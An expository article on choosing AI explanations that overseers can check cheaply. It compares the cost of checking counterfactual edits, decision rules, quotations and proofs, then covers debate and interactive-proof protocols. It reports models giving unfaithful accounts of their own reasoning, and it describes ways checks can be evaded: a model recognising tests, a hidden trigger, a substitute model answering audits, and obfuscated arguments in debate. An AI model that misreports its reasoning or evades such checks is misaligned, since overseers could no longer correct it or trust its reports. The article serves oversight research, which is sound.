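# Cheap verifiability as a design criterion for AI explanations used in oversight

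## What an overseer can check when a model explains itself

Cheap verifiability is a criterion for choosing among the explanations an AI system can give of its own output. It favours explanations that someone can test with little effort, often by running the system again on a slightly different input. The idea is part of scalable oversight, the study of how people or weaker AI models can supervise models whose work they lack the ability or resources to do themselves. The overseer is whoever decides whether to accept the stronger model's output.

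Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, give the example of a language model that reads hundreds of pages of a company's records and answers yes or no for each law the company may have broken. A human expert could read the same pages, but the expense would defeat the purpose of using the model. Sometimes the overseer also lacks the skill to do the task. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, consider users who receive arguments they could not have produced, such as long derivations, and note that reading such an argument does not settle whether to accept its conclusion.

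Models explain their decisions in fluent prose, but the explanations can be false. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car either stays on course and kills four men or swerves and kills four women. The model chose to stay on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. The wording of the first explanation did not reveal this inconsistency, but one more run of the model did. Across 18 models, explanations generally helped other models predict what the explaining model would do. But between 5 and 15 percent of them, depending on the explaining model, led all five predicting models to predict wrongly.

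A model acting as an overseer depends on another model's account of its work at least as much as a human overseer does. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), when one language model reviews another's work, it often relies mainly on a written account of the steps taken and the sources cross-checked, which is not necessarily an accurate record of what the other model did.

### Claims about the answer and claims about the model

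An explanation can support the claim that a model's output is correct, or it can make a claim about the model, either why it gave that output or what it would do on other inputs. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) expresses this difference with two functions. The function *f* maps each input *X* to its correct output, and *g* maps *X* to the model's actual output. The model is wrong wherever *f(X)* ≠ *g(X)*.

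Which of these someone needs to know depends on their role. In Chen and colleagues' account, a loan officer mainly wants to get *f* right. A refused applicant may care more about *g*, and most about the model's errors, which are grounds for an appeal. An auditor wants to know whether *g* and the errors comply with the law. They argue from causal diagrams that explanations derived from the model can improve a person's understanding of the model (*g*), but can't improve their understanding of the right answer (*f*) or of where the model errs unless they already know something about the task.

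A model can give a correct answer and a false account of how it reached that answer, even for a simple sum. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how a Claude model added 36 and 59. The model correctly answered 95 and, when asked how it got there, described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. But when researchers traced the computations inside the network, they found one path that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that worked out the last digit, with the two combining at the end. Anyone can check the answer by adding, but the researchers had to look inside the network to find out that the model's account was false.

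### A refused loan

Consider an invented lender that uses a model to decide on loan applications. An applicant earns €2,400 a month and pays €1,080 a month on existing debts, so her debt ratio (debt payments divided by income) is 45 percent. The lender's written policy requires refusal above 40 percent. The model refuses her, and it could explain the refusal in four ways:

- A counterfactual edit, which is a changed input on which the model would have answered differently: "With a monthly income of €3,000 and everything else the same, this application would have been approved."
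- A decision rule, which covers every input that meets some condition: "Every application with a debt ratio above 40 percent is refused."
- Cited evidence, a quotation or reference in support of the answer: "The March bank statement contains the line 'loan repayments, €1,080'."
- A proof, a formal argument whose every step a simple program can check: "The policy requires refusal if debt payments exceed 40 percent of income. Income is €2,400, and 40 percent of that is €960. Debt payments are €1,080, which is more than €960. Therefore the policy requires refusal."

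The edit and the rule are claims about the model. If "correct" means what the policy requires, the proof is a claim about the answer, and it would hold even if the model had never used the policy. The bank statement line also supports the answer, and it becomes a claim about the model only if the explanation also gives that line as the model's reason.

Suppose the model refuses everyone from the applicant's district and approves people from elsewhere with the same debts. The proof is still valid and the refusal is still correct under the policy, but the decision rule misdescribes how the model decides. Or suppose the model does refuse everyone above 40 percent, but the policy allows 50 percent for applicants with a guarantor, and the applicant has one. Then the rule accurately describes the model, but the refusal is a mistake.

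False explanations of credit decisions have reached the courts. In the EU Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her as not creditworthy. Yet the information the assessment company gave her showed very good credit standing, according to the Austrian court that referred the case. That court pointed out that a right to information means little if the company can supply incorrect information. The Court of Justice held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied, and that a complex formula alone would not be enough. It suggested that telling her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result could be clear enough, which is an explanation by counterfactual edit. She could understand such an explanation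 at once, but checking it would require running the assessment again on the changed data.

### What it takes to check, and what a check shows

One such test is a re-run, in which the overseer runs the same model again in a fresh context, on the same input or a changed one. If the context still contained the model's statement about the €3,000 income, the model might approve the changed application merely to stay consistent with that statement. Guan and colleagues base their method on the fact that an overseer who controls the machine can save the model's state and restore it later, so that no answer depends on questions asked in the meantime. This guarantee fails if the model can write to outside storage that the overseer does not also restore.

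Checking an explanation can take model runs, computation, or a person's time and expertise, and these are hard to convert into one another. Zhang and colleagues point out that people can struggle with checks that take a computer very little computation. Most people can compare two entries in a timetable, but reading a long proof in one go may take more attention or knowledge than the reader has.

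Informativeness is how much a true explanation narrows down what the model might do, or whether its answer is right. The decision rule is more informative than the counterfactual edit above because, if true, it settles what the model does with every application above 40 percent, rather than with one altered application.

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what determined the model's output, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that human judgment should not be used to measure faithfulness, because anyone who could recognize a faithful explanation by reading it would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlights would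 help people make better decisions, since highlighted punctuation would make them suspicious, but every highlight would misstate what the model relied on. They worry most about a judge who mistakes a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a reoffending prediction for the model's real reasoning. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) adopts a definition by Camburu under which a good argument for the answer, such as the proof of the loan refusal, does not count as a faithful explanation either.

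Mayne and colleagues instead define a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict what the model does on related inputs. An overseer can test this by re-running the model, which is a large practical advantage, but the standard is weaker than requiring the explanation to describe the model's actual process. Claude's explanation that it adds by carrying the 1 would pass as long as its sums are correct, even though it misdescribes how Claude computes them.

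A checking procedure is complete if true claims pass it, and sound if false claims rarely do. Zhang and colleagues analyse both properties for a human checker who makes mistakes. In their example, a model draws up a conference schedule and claims that it contains no conflicts. The schedule has to meet *J* requirements, such as that two sessions with the same speaker do not overlap. The organiser picks one requirement at random and compares it with the records. If there is a conflict, the check exposes it with a probability of at least 1/*J*, or *c*/*J* if the organiser makes the comparison correctly with probability *c*. With 50 requirements and *c* = 0.9, the guaranteed chance of exposing a conflict is only 1.8 percent per check. One failed check is enough to reject the schedule, but a passed check is only weak evidence that it has no conflicts. More checks make the procedure sounder, but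 they also give the organiser more chances to misread a correct entry and reject a good schedule.

### The criterion and the worry against it

Among explanations that tell the overseer enough, prefer those whose falsity would be cheap to find.

The criterion is about falsity because of the imbalance in the schedule example. Jacovi and Goldberg note similarly that one well-chosen case can refute an explanation, while establishing it could require checking a very large number of inputs, perhaps all of them. Passing a check supports an explanation only if a false explanation would have had a fair chance of failing. The criterion also requires an explanation to give the overseer enough information, which excludes empty statements. "The application was refused because its score was too low" may be easy to confirm, but it is no use to a loan officer or an auditor. How much information is enough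 depends on the decision. A well-supported claim about the answer may be enough to settle one application, but deciding whether the model should go on handling applications requires claims about the model. The criterion covers both decisions, so it goes further than its forerunner. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help people decide only to the extent that they make the answer easier to verify.

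The main worry is that the claims that are easiest to check may matter least. Anyone can find the €1,080 line in the bank statement within a minute, but it doesn't show whether the model treats applicants from one district worse than others, which matters far more to the lender. An overseer who rewards explanations for being checkable could collect many statements that are true but matter little.

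Easy checks can also stop measuring what they are meant to measure. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) warns of "verification theater" in scientific reviewing, where authors can game a checklist that asks for a paragraph of justification, while a test that runs the code yields evidence. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that a model could likewise pass an easy-to-compute automatic score for explanations of a model's internal states without being faithful.

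Some of the best measurements of the problem come from medicine. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes, which are programs that draft the doctor's notes. They then told two AI models to try to refute 5,898 suspected errors, with a third model to break ties. The reviewing models upheld 32.2 percent of the suspected errors in a dose or measured value, but only 6.1 percent of the suspected omissions. A reviewer can check a dose in the note against the transcript, but to confirm an omission it has to judge what the note should have contained. These figures alone do not prove that the reviewers rejected real omissions. When Fox and colleagues gave one of the reviewing models a more lenient instruction, the share of suspected errors it upheld in a sample rose from 9.3 to 79.0 percent, and most of the difference between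 categories disappeared.

The team's companion study, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), avoids this difficulty by planting the errors. The researchers deleted a known fact from some notes and added or altered one in others, then had AI judges score each damaged note and its original. They measured how reliably the damaged note got the lower score, with 0.5 equal to chance. Eight judge designs reached 0.79 to 0.94 for additions and alterations but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Yet omissions made up 54 to 86 percent of all errors in three published audits by human reviewers. This weakness may be specific to AI judges, since physicians in a separate study caught omissions about as often as other errors.

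An explanation of the refused loan has the same weakness. Every statement in it may be true even if it omits the applicant's district, which leaves no statement about the district to test. In the medical study, detection improved when the judge first listed the facts established by the consultation transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The more sensitive of two such methods caught 36.9 percent of the notes with omissions, with a false alarm rate of 6.2 percent. The loan model's overseer could likewise list the factors that ought not to matter and re-run the model with each one changed, whether or not the explanation mentions it. But she has no transcript to draw the list from, so she has to think of the factors herself and won't test any that don't occur to her.

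## How many model runs each kind of explanation takes to check

The overseer needs another run of the loan model for each factor she changes. The number of runs needed to check an explanation depends on its claim, and ranges from none to millions for the four explanations of the refused loan. The estimates below assume at first that the model always gives the same output for the same application, and that the test applications resemble those the lender receives.

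### The changed application

To check the counterfactual edit, the overseer changes the monthly income to €3,000, leaves everything else the same and runs the model once. The edit is valid if the model approves the application and invalid if it refuses. This result leaves no statistical doubt, because the claim concerns a single application.

However, the applicant probably wants to know the smallest change that would have worked. If the model follows the lender's policy, an income of €2,700 would have been enough, because her debt payments of €1,080 are exactly 40 percent of that. The overseer can't learn this from a single run at €3,000, which shows only that the model approves the application at that income.

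To show that an edit is minimal, the overseer has to rule out every smaller edit. Suppose she considers only changes in income, in whole euros, and knows that a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal. Then she can show that €2,700 is the minimum with two runs, if the model approves at €2,700 and refuses at €2,699, because the refusal rules out all lower incomes. Without that knowledge, she would have to try every income between the original and €2,700, because the model might refuse at €2,699 and approve at €2,650.

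The other fields on the form make the search larger. Cutting the debt payments by €120 would also bring the ratio down to 40 percent. Whether that is a smaller change than €300 of extra income depends on how the overseer measures distance. One common measure counts the fields that change. If a form has 30 yes-or-no fields and the explanation claims that at least four must change, there are 4,525 ways to change three or fewer, and the claim is false if any of these changes flips the output.

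*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) proposes sampling instead of trying everything. The auditor draws random inputs that are no farther from the original input than the supposedly nearest edit. If one of them gets a different output, the auditor has found a closer edit and repeats the process within the new, smaller distance. If none does, the explanation gains some support. The paper acknowledges that the method may work badly in some cases. One reason may be that, with 30 numerical fields, only about one in a billion random points in a ball lies within half its radius, so sampling could easily miss an edit half as far away.

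An edit can be much more informative if it is minimal. Yadav and colleagues show this for linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of the fields with a threshold. The nearest edit, in straight-line distance, changes each field in proportion to its weight. An auditor can therefore tell from one such edit whether the model uses the applicant's district, because the edit leaves the district alone only if the model ignores it. But the auditor has to know that the model is linear and that the edit is the nearest. A lender that wanted to hide its use of the district could supply a valid edit that changes only the income, and one run would confirm that this edit changes the decision, but not that it is the nearest.

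### The rule

The decision rule "Every application with a debt ratio above 40 percent is refused" covers applications nobody has submitted yet. One approval above 40 percent refutes it, but proving it would require testing every possible application. Refusals in a smaller test only put a probable upper limit on how often the rule fails.

Let *e* be the share of applications above 40 percent that the model approves, contrary to the rule. If the overseer draws one of these applications at random, she misses the problem with probability 1 − *e*. With *n* independent draws, she misses it every time with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. She wants this probability to be no more than some small number *d*:

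(1 − *e*)^*n* ≤ *d*, which gives *n* ≥ ln *d* / ln(1 − *e*), or roughly ln(1/*d*) / *e*.

For *e* = 1 percent and *d* = 5 percent, *n* is 299. If the model refuses all 299 applications, the overseer can be 95 percent confident that the rule fails on less than 1 percent of the applications it covers. Lowering that bound to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 runs, and lowering it to one in a million takes about 3 million. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) uses the same calculation for unsafe behaviour that appears only on rare inputs. Doctors know a version of it as the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons who reported no complications in *n* operations that the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*.

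The 95 percent figure means that a rule failing on at least 1 percent of applications has at most a 5 percent chance of passing all 299 runs. The probability that a passing rule is good also depends on how often the model produces bad rules.

Raising the confidence level from 95 to 99.9 percent increases the number of runs needed only from 299 to 688. Ruling out rarer exceptions takes many more runs, since the number grows tenfold each time the tolerated share of exceptions falls tenfold. The number of runs does not depend on how many fields the form has or how many conditions are in the rule.

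A badly wrong rule usually fails within a few runs. Suppose the model ignores debts and refuses only people from the applicant's district, while 90 percent of applicants with high debts live elsewhere. The first run then has a 90 percent chance of exposing the rule. A nearly correct rule is harder to catch. Suppose the model makes an exception only for employees of one company, who make up 0.5 percent of the applicants above the 40 percent debt threshold. There is a 22 percent chance that none of the 299 runs would include one of them. An overseer who suspected the exception could test it with one more run, by changing the employer on a refused application to that company.

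Knowing how the model works can also replace sampling. A model is monotone if changing a field in the applicant's favour never turns an approval into a refusal. If the overseer knows that the model is monotone, and knows which direction favours the applicant in every field, she can test the most favourable application the rule covers, with a debt ratio just above 40 percent and the best possible value in every other field. If the model refuses that application, it refuses all the others the rule covers, so one run shows that the rule has no exceptions. A developer can build a simple scoring model to be monotone, but an overseer has no reason to assume that a language model that reads bank statements is monotone.

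### When the model can try again

The figure of 299 runs applies to a single rule. If the model can offer a new rule whenever one fails, a bad rule may eventually pass by luck. If 20 bad rules each fail on 1 percent of applications, the chance that at least one passes all 299 of its runs is 64 percent.

Neider and Ghosh (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Explanations of Machine Learning Models via Syntax-Guided Synthesis*, deal with this by making the test harder each time. In their system, one program proposes a logical formula to describe a model's behaviour and another tests it on random inputs. Any input on which the formula fails goes back to the first program, which has to account for it in its next proposal. In round *i*, the number of test inputs is

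(1/*e*) × (*i* ln 2 − ln *d*), rounded up.

With *e* = 1 percent and *d* = 5 percent, this is 369 inputs in the first round, 439 in the second and 993 in the tenth. Because of the extra term, a bad formula passes with probability at most *d*/2 in the first round, *d*/4 in the second, and so on, so the total stays below *d* however many rounds there are. An overseer can use the same schedule for a model that keeps revising its explanation, as long as she draws fresh applications each time.

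### Rules with exceptions

A model might instead give a rule with a stated precision, such as "97 percent of applications with a debt ratio above 40 percent are refused". A single approval doesn't refute this rule, so the overseer has to estimate a percentage. Yadav and colleagues use a standard inequality, under which the chance that an estimate from *n* samples is off by *D* or more is at most 2 exp(−2*D*²*n*). The number of runs needed grows with 1/*D*². At 95 percent confidence, 738 runs are enough to estimate the precision to within 5 percentage points, and 18,445 are enough to estimate it to within 1 point. These numbers are high partly because the bound holds for any precision. If the true figure is close to 97 percent, the usual statistical approximation gives about 1,100 runs for an accuracy of 1 point, which is still several times the 299.

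Yadav and colleagues conclude that an auditor who expects false explanations may do better to ignore them. To find out whether the model uses the district, the auditor can run pairs of applications that differ only in the district, and the number of runs needed grows with 1/*D* rather than 1/*D*². Explanations save work when they are true. In experiments on decision trees, which reach an output through a series of questions about the input, the team gave an auditor the path the tree had followed for each input. For the largest tree trained on credit-default data, the auditor needed an average of 54 queries to discover that the model used the customer's sex, compared with 905 for random testing.

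Precision is also easy to raise by making a rule narrower. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) introduced a program that searches for rules with an estimated precision of at least 95 percent and gives priority to those with the greatest coverage, the share of all inputs that meet the rule's condition. One of its rules for a model of loan defaults was that the model predicts a bad loan when the credit score is 649 or below. Across three models of the same lending data, the rules had an average precision of 96.7 to 99.7 percent and covered 16.6 to 28.6 percent of cases. On data about people released from prison, average coverage was only 1.1 to 6.8 percent.

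Adding a condition to a rule can never increase its coverage. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a rule that repeats every detail of one input is always valid but of little use. For a person close to a model's decision boundary, their program produced a rule with nine conditions, including age range, race, occupation and marital status. An overseer should therefore ask for coverage along with precision. Measuring coverage takes no model runs, since it only requires counting the applications that meet the rule's conditions.

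A precision figure also depends on which inputs the tester draws. *Towards Trustable Explainable AI* (Ignatiev, 2020) reports experiments that used logic solvers to search all possible inputs for exceptions to Anchors rules. For models built from many decision trees, 3.0 percent of the rules on the lending data had an exception, compared with 99.7 percent on German credit data. In another experiment, on small neural networks, the Anchors program estimated a precision of 99 percent, but approximate counts over all possible inputs gave averages of 87 percent for lending data and 67 percent for income data. These results show that a precision figure means little without a description of the inputs behind it, but they don't show that the rules would fail as often in practice, because many possible inputs describe people who could hardly exist.

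### The quotation

Cited evidence needs up to three checks. The first is whether the quotation exists. The overseer searches the March bank statement for "loan repayments, €1,080", which takes no model run and almost no time. A simple program can do the same for thousands of quotations if it allows for differences in spacing and punctuation.

She then has to read the context to decide whether the line supports the refusal. The policy concerns monthly payments. If the February and April statements show repayments of €300, the March figure may include a one-off payment, and the applicant's usual debt ratio may be well below 40 percent. The quotation would still be accurate. This check takes the reader's time, and the more context she needs, the longer it takes.

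If the explanation also gives the line as the model's reason, she can remove it and run the model again. The result is harder to interpret than the result of a counterfactual edit. The model may still refuse because the same figure appears on the application form, even if it originally took the figure from the bank statement. She would have to remove both, and perhaps try each removal separately. If the model then approves, the line made a difference, but the gap left in the statement may also have affected the result. Replacing €1,080 with a smaller figure everywhere it appears avoids the gap and turns the test into a check of a counterfactual edit.

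### The proof

A program can check the loan proof without running the model. The computation grows with the length of the proof, which may be millions of steps long for harder claims, but the overseer doesn't have to read the steps.

She does have to read what the proof assumes and what it concludes. The income and debt figures must match the documents, and the policy in the proof must match the lender's. If the formal version leaves out an exception for applicants with a guarantor, the refusal may be wrong even though every step passes. In the loan example, this reading takes a few minutes. For a proof that a large program is secure, the formal definition of "secure" may be long and technical, and reading it could take most of the expert's time.

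If the proof passes and the overseer has read its premises correctly, she can conclude without sampling error that the refusal follows from the policy, whatever the model's reasons for refusing were.

### Finding an explanation is harder than checking it

Someone has to find the explanation first, usually the explaining model or its owner, and this can take far more runs than the check.

The obvious way to find the nearest counterfactual edit is to change one field at a time, then two, and so on. If a form has *d* fields and the nearest edit changes *m* of them, the number of runs grows roughly as *d*^*m*. *A query-optimal algorithm for finding counterfactuals* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives a method for monotone models that depends much less on the length of the form. The number of runs it needs depends mainly on how many fields can each flip the output on their own for some input,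 and the paper proves that no method can do much better in general. Once someone has found the edit, a single run confirms that it changes the output.

The gap is even larger for rules without exceptions. In *The Query Complexity of Certification*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022) prove that finding such a rule for an arbitrary model takes at least on the order of 2^*k* runs, where *k* is the number of conditions that suffice. For 20 conditions, that is about a million runs. For monotone models, the number grows far more slowly as *k* increases. Allowing a few exceptions also helps. *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (2021) gives an efficient way to find short, mostly accurate rules for most inputs of any model. But its guarantee is for inputs drawn uniformly at random, and loan applicants are not spread evenly over all possible combinations of answers.

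Access to the inside of the model doesn't remove the difficulty. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) studied this for neural networks in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. Deciding whether some change to at most *k* fields flips the output is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems where every "yes" comes with evidence that a computer can check quickly, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in it. Here the evidence is the edit. Deciding whether a rule has no exceptions is coNP-complete, which means that every "no" comes with evidence that is quick to check, namely an exception. Most researchers believe that no similarly short evidence exists in general for a "yes". So the difference between the edit and the rule is not specific to the loan example. Finding the shortest rule without exceptions is harder still.

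Some explanations are hard to find even for models that people consider easy to interpret. Decision trees allow quick answers about the smallest edit and about whether a rule has exceptions, but Barceló and colleagues show that finding the shortest rule is NP-complete for a closely related class of models. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) review a further result that applies when a rule for one decision may have some exceptions. Finding a version of the rule from which no condition can be dropped is then NP-hard, even for a decision tree. They prove that the task becomes tractable if the explanation only has to name the fields that settle the output on average across a fixed dataset. This also works for neural networks, but a good average could hide a group of applicants whose decisions depend on other fields.

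These results describe the worst case, and real models are sometimes easier. Ignatiev reports that solvers can produce exception-free rules for tree-based models of practical size, but only for neural networks of modest size. The solver can also record a proof that the rule holds, which the overseer can check with a separate program. Nobody has a comparable method for large language models, so an overseer can't get a guarantee that an edit is minimal or a rule is exception-free. She can reasonably ask for valid edits and for rules that pass a stated number of random tests.

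### What a re-run takes for granted

All these figures depend on the overseer running the right model. Yadav and colleagues note that if the model's owner answers all queries with another model, the auditor cannot detect it. They suggest giving the model to a trusted third party. Another option is cryptographic evidence of which model ran. The problem can also arise without deceit, for example if the lender updates the model between the refusal and the check.

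The model's outputs may also vary from run to run, as those of language models often do. If the model approves the €3,000 application 60 percent of the time, a single run has only that chance of confirming the edit. The original refusal may also have been due to chance, in which case an approval after the change is no evidence that income mattered. The overseer then has to run both versions repeatedly and compare their approval rates. Estimating each rate to within 10 percentage points takes 185 runs per version, by the inequality above. She could make the outputs repeatable by fixing the model's random choices, but she would then be testing a setting that real applicants may not face.

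Sampling also requires test inputs that are typical of real use. Suppose seasonal workers make up 0.1 percent of the test applications but 30 percent of those at a new branch. A test of 299 applications has a 74 percent chance of including no seasonal workers. If the model might fail for all seasonal workers and nobody else, a bound proved by Srivastava implies that no estimate from such a test can guarantee an average error below 5.6 percentage points for the failure rate at the new branch. More runs on the same kind of sample would help only slowly. An overseer who knew that seasonal workers mattered could improve the estimate immediately by adding them to the sample.

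A more troubling possibility is that the model recognises a test and behaves differently, in which case even a very large sample contains none of the behaviour that matters. Srivastava also proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that unsafe behaviour could depend on a secret signal which no tester with realistic computing power could find. Such deliberate sabotage is an extreme case, but a model might also recognise a test because an application has suspiciously round numbers or no supporting documents. Overseers can make this less likely by changing a single field in a real application instead of inventing a new one. If they have access to the network's internals, they can also try to estimate how often rare failures occur without sampling them.

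A low failure rate per run can still mean many failures in use. A rule that fails on 1 percent of the applications it covers fails about 100 times in 10,000. Someone looking for an exception who submits 100 varied applications has a 63 percent chance of finding one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem for AI agents that might carry out a dangerous task in several steps. In one example, testers try each of four steps ten times and the agent always fails. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, testers can conclude with 97.5 percent confidence that it has at most a 1 percent chance of completing the task within 169 attempts at individual steps. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, they can conclude this for only 10 attempts.

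### Costs compared

The figures in this table are for 95 percent confidence and a model with repeatable outputs.

| Format | Claim | Cheapest check | Model runs | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual edit | Valid: the model approves at €3,000 | Run the changed application | 1 | Whether a smaller change would do, and how the model treats other applications |
| Counterfactual edit | Minimal: the model refuses every closer application | Test just below the claimed minimum if the model is monotone and only income may change; otherwise search or sample | 2 in the simple case; thousands or more with many fields | Closer edits that the sample missed |
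| Decision rule | The model refuses every application above 40 percent | Run random applications above 40 percent | 1 exception refutes it; 299 clean runs limit exceptions to under 1 percent, about 3,000 to under 0.1 percent, about 3 million to under one in a million | Rarer exceptions, and whether the refusals are correct |
| Decision rule with exceptions | The model refuses 97 percent of applications above 40 percent | Estimate the percentage from random applications | 738 to within 5 points; about 1,100 to 18,445 to within 1 point | Which applicants are the exceptions |
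| Cited evidence | The quotation exists | Search the document | 0 | Whether it supports the refusal |
| Cited evidence | The quotation supports the refusal | Read it in context | 0 | Whether the model used it |
| Cited evidence | The model relied on the quotation | Remove or change it and run again | 1, or more if the information appears elsewhere | What else the model relied on |
| Proof | The policy requires refusal | Run a proof checker, then read the premises and conclusion | 0 | How the model decided, and whether it would follow the policy in other cases |

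## Interactive proofs and debate in theory

A person can read the loan proof in a minute, but a model's answer may rest on millions of steps, and some of them may need human judgment, which no proof checker can supply. An overseer who can question the model doesn't have to go through them all. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover exchanges messages with a much weaker verifier. The prover claims that a stated procedure, applied to a stated input, gives a certain result, and the verifier accepts or rejects that claim. The verifier saves work because the prover's replies narrow down where an error could be, or because a false result would require so many errors that a few random checks would find one.

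### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a zero-sum game in which two models argue before a human judge. Both models see the question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge decides which gave the most true and useful information.

Suppose a judge asks how many prime numbers there are from 1 to 16. The right answer is 6, but a model named Alice answers 7, and her opponent Bob disputes it. Alice has to split her total, and she claims 4 primes from 1 to 8 and 3 from 9 to 16. Bob disputes the count for 9 to 16. Alice splits it into 1 prime from 9 to 12 and 2 from 13 to 16, and Bob disputes the count for 13 to 16. She then claims 1 prime in 13 and 14, and 1 in 15 and 16. Bob disputes the last pair, so Alice has to say which of the two numbers is prime, and she names 15. Bob wins because the judge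 can check that 15 is divisible by 3.

The judge has tested one number and checked that each pair of counts adds up to the count it was split from. Because the counts must add up, if her total is false, Alice must give a false count for at least one half at every step. If she had answered 6, she could have given correct counts at every split. For the primes up to a billion, the debate takes about 30 splits instead of 4, and the judge still tests only one number. The debaters do most of the computation, since Bob has to know which half is wrong.

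Irving and colleagues also intend the format for debates in ordinary language. In their example, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A debater who switches to a new argument, for example by proposing Hawaii, loses. The debate therefore follows a single line, without covering beaches or the weather, until it reaches a point that the judge can settle.

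To find out how far this method reaches, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an arbitrary fast program *H*. If *H* reads one argument *x* and no reply, it can confirm a "yes" to any problem in NP, because *x* can supply the evidence. If an opponent can reply with *y*, Alice wins when

there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, *H*(question, *x*, *y*) accepts.

Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, debate between perfect players solves every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps. This class includes perfect play in board games with a limit on the number of moves. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy, because they don't expect real models to solve all such problems.

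The guarantee requires one debater to argue well for the truth. If Bob had disputed the numbers from 1 to 8, Alice could have defended her correct count of 4, and the judge would have accepted a total of 7. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues regard this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting.

### What the judge has to read

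A fast program may still have to read a very long debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the bits the judge has to read. In their protocol, Alice writes down the result of every elementary step of the calculation, and Bob points to one step whose result doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the result of that step and its two inputs. For a calculation of *s* steps, this takes log₂ *s* + 3 bits, which is 23 bits for a million steps and 43 for a trillion.

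They prove that, for every problem debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. No protocol can do much better, because if the answer depends on all *n* bits of the input, the judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits, and choosing them at random lowers that minimum by at most about three. The paper also gives a figure of around 20 bits for a million-bit input, however complex the problem. But by its own formulas, 20 is about the minimum, and its protocol needs more for longer calculations on the same input.

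Bits are also a poor measure of a person's effort, since one step of a legal argument may take a page to state. And in the theorem, both debaters have unlimited computation.

### Debaters with limited computation

Debate is of little use if the honest side needs more computation than any model has. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduced a form of debate in which the honest debater can win with little more computation than the task itself takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computation. For a procedure of *T* steps, the honest debater needs on the order of *T* log *T* steps.

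Their example is a long contract drafted by a language model, in which a misplaced comma could cost millions. A lawyer can judge any one passage, but reading the whole contract for every training example would be far too expensive. Instead, one model writes out its reasoning for every passage, the other flags a step as wrong, and the lawyer judges that step, so the number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the contract. Each model can also query a fresh copy of the other that hasn't received the earlier messages.

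People often disagree about such judgments, so the debaters may have to argue about probabilities. In a review of studies on caffeine and learning, one model might leave out a study and state that three quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in it. If the other model objects, human raters look at the study. The first model wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters.

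Small errors in these probabilities could add up over a long procedure. The guarantee therefore requires that if every probability shifts by a small amount, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most *K* times that amount. The number of human judgments grows with *K*², and the constants in the published protocol put it in the millions even for *K* = 1. A version of the proof that the team checked by computer uses different constants, but a fixed number of judgments can still be very large.

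The protocol also covers only answers that a person with enough time could confirm by reading the whole written argument. The debaters must predict human judgments very accurately, which real models may not be able to do.

### Flaws that nobody can find

In doubly-efficient debate, one model has to write out its argument in full. In the original form of debate, a debater gives details only where the opponent disputes a claim. This takes much less work but allows a form of cheating that the researcher Beth Barnes described in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into hard ones, so that the argument contains a flaw an honest opponent can't find with reasonable effort.

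Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate the problem using a number *x* that is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that *x* is not prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. Alice claims that *x* is prime. She divides the smaller numbers into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he would have to factor *x* to find out which, so he can only guess. If he guesses wrong, Alice can defend the claim he picked and win. Such arguments also came up in Barnes's early experiments with debate.

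In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true. He no longer has to find the flaw. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one small enough for a person to judge. Alice gains if Bob was wrong in the direction she named and loses if he was wrong in the other direction, in proportion to the size of the error.

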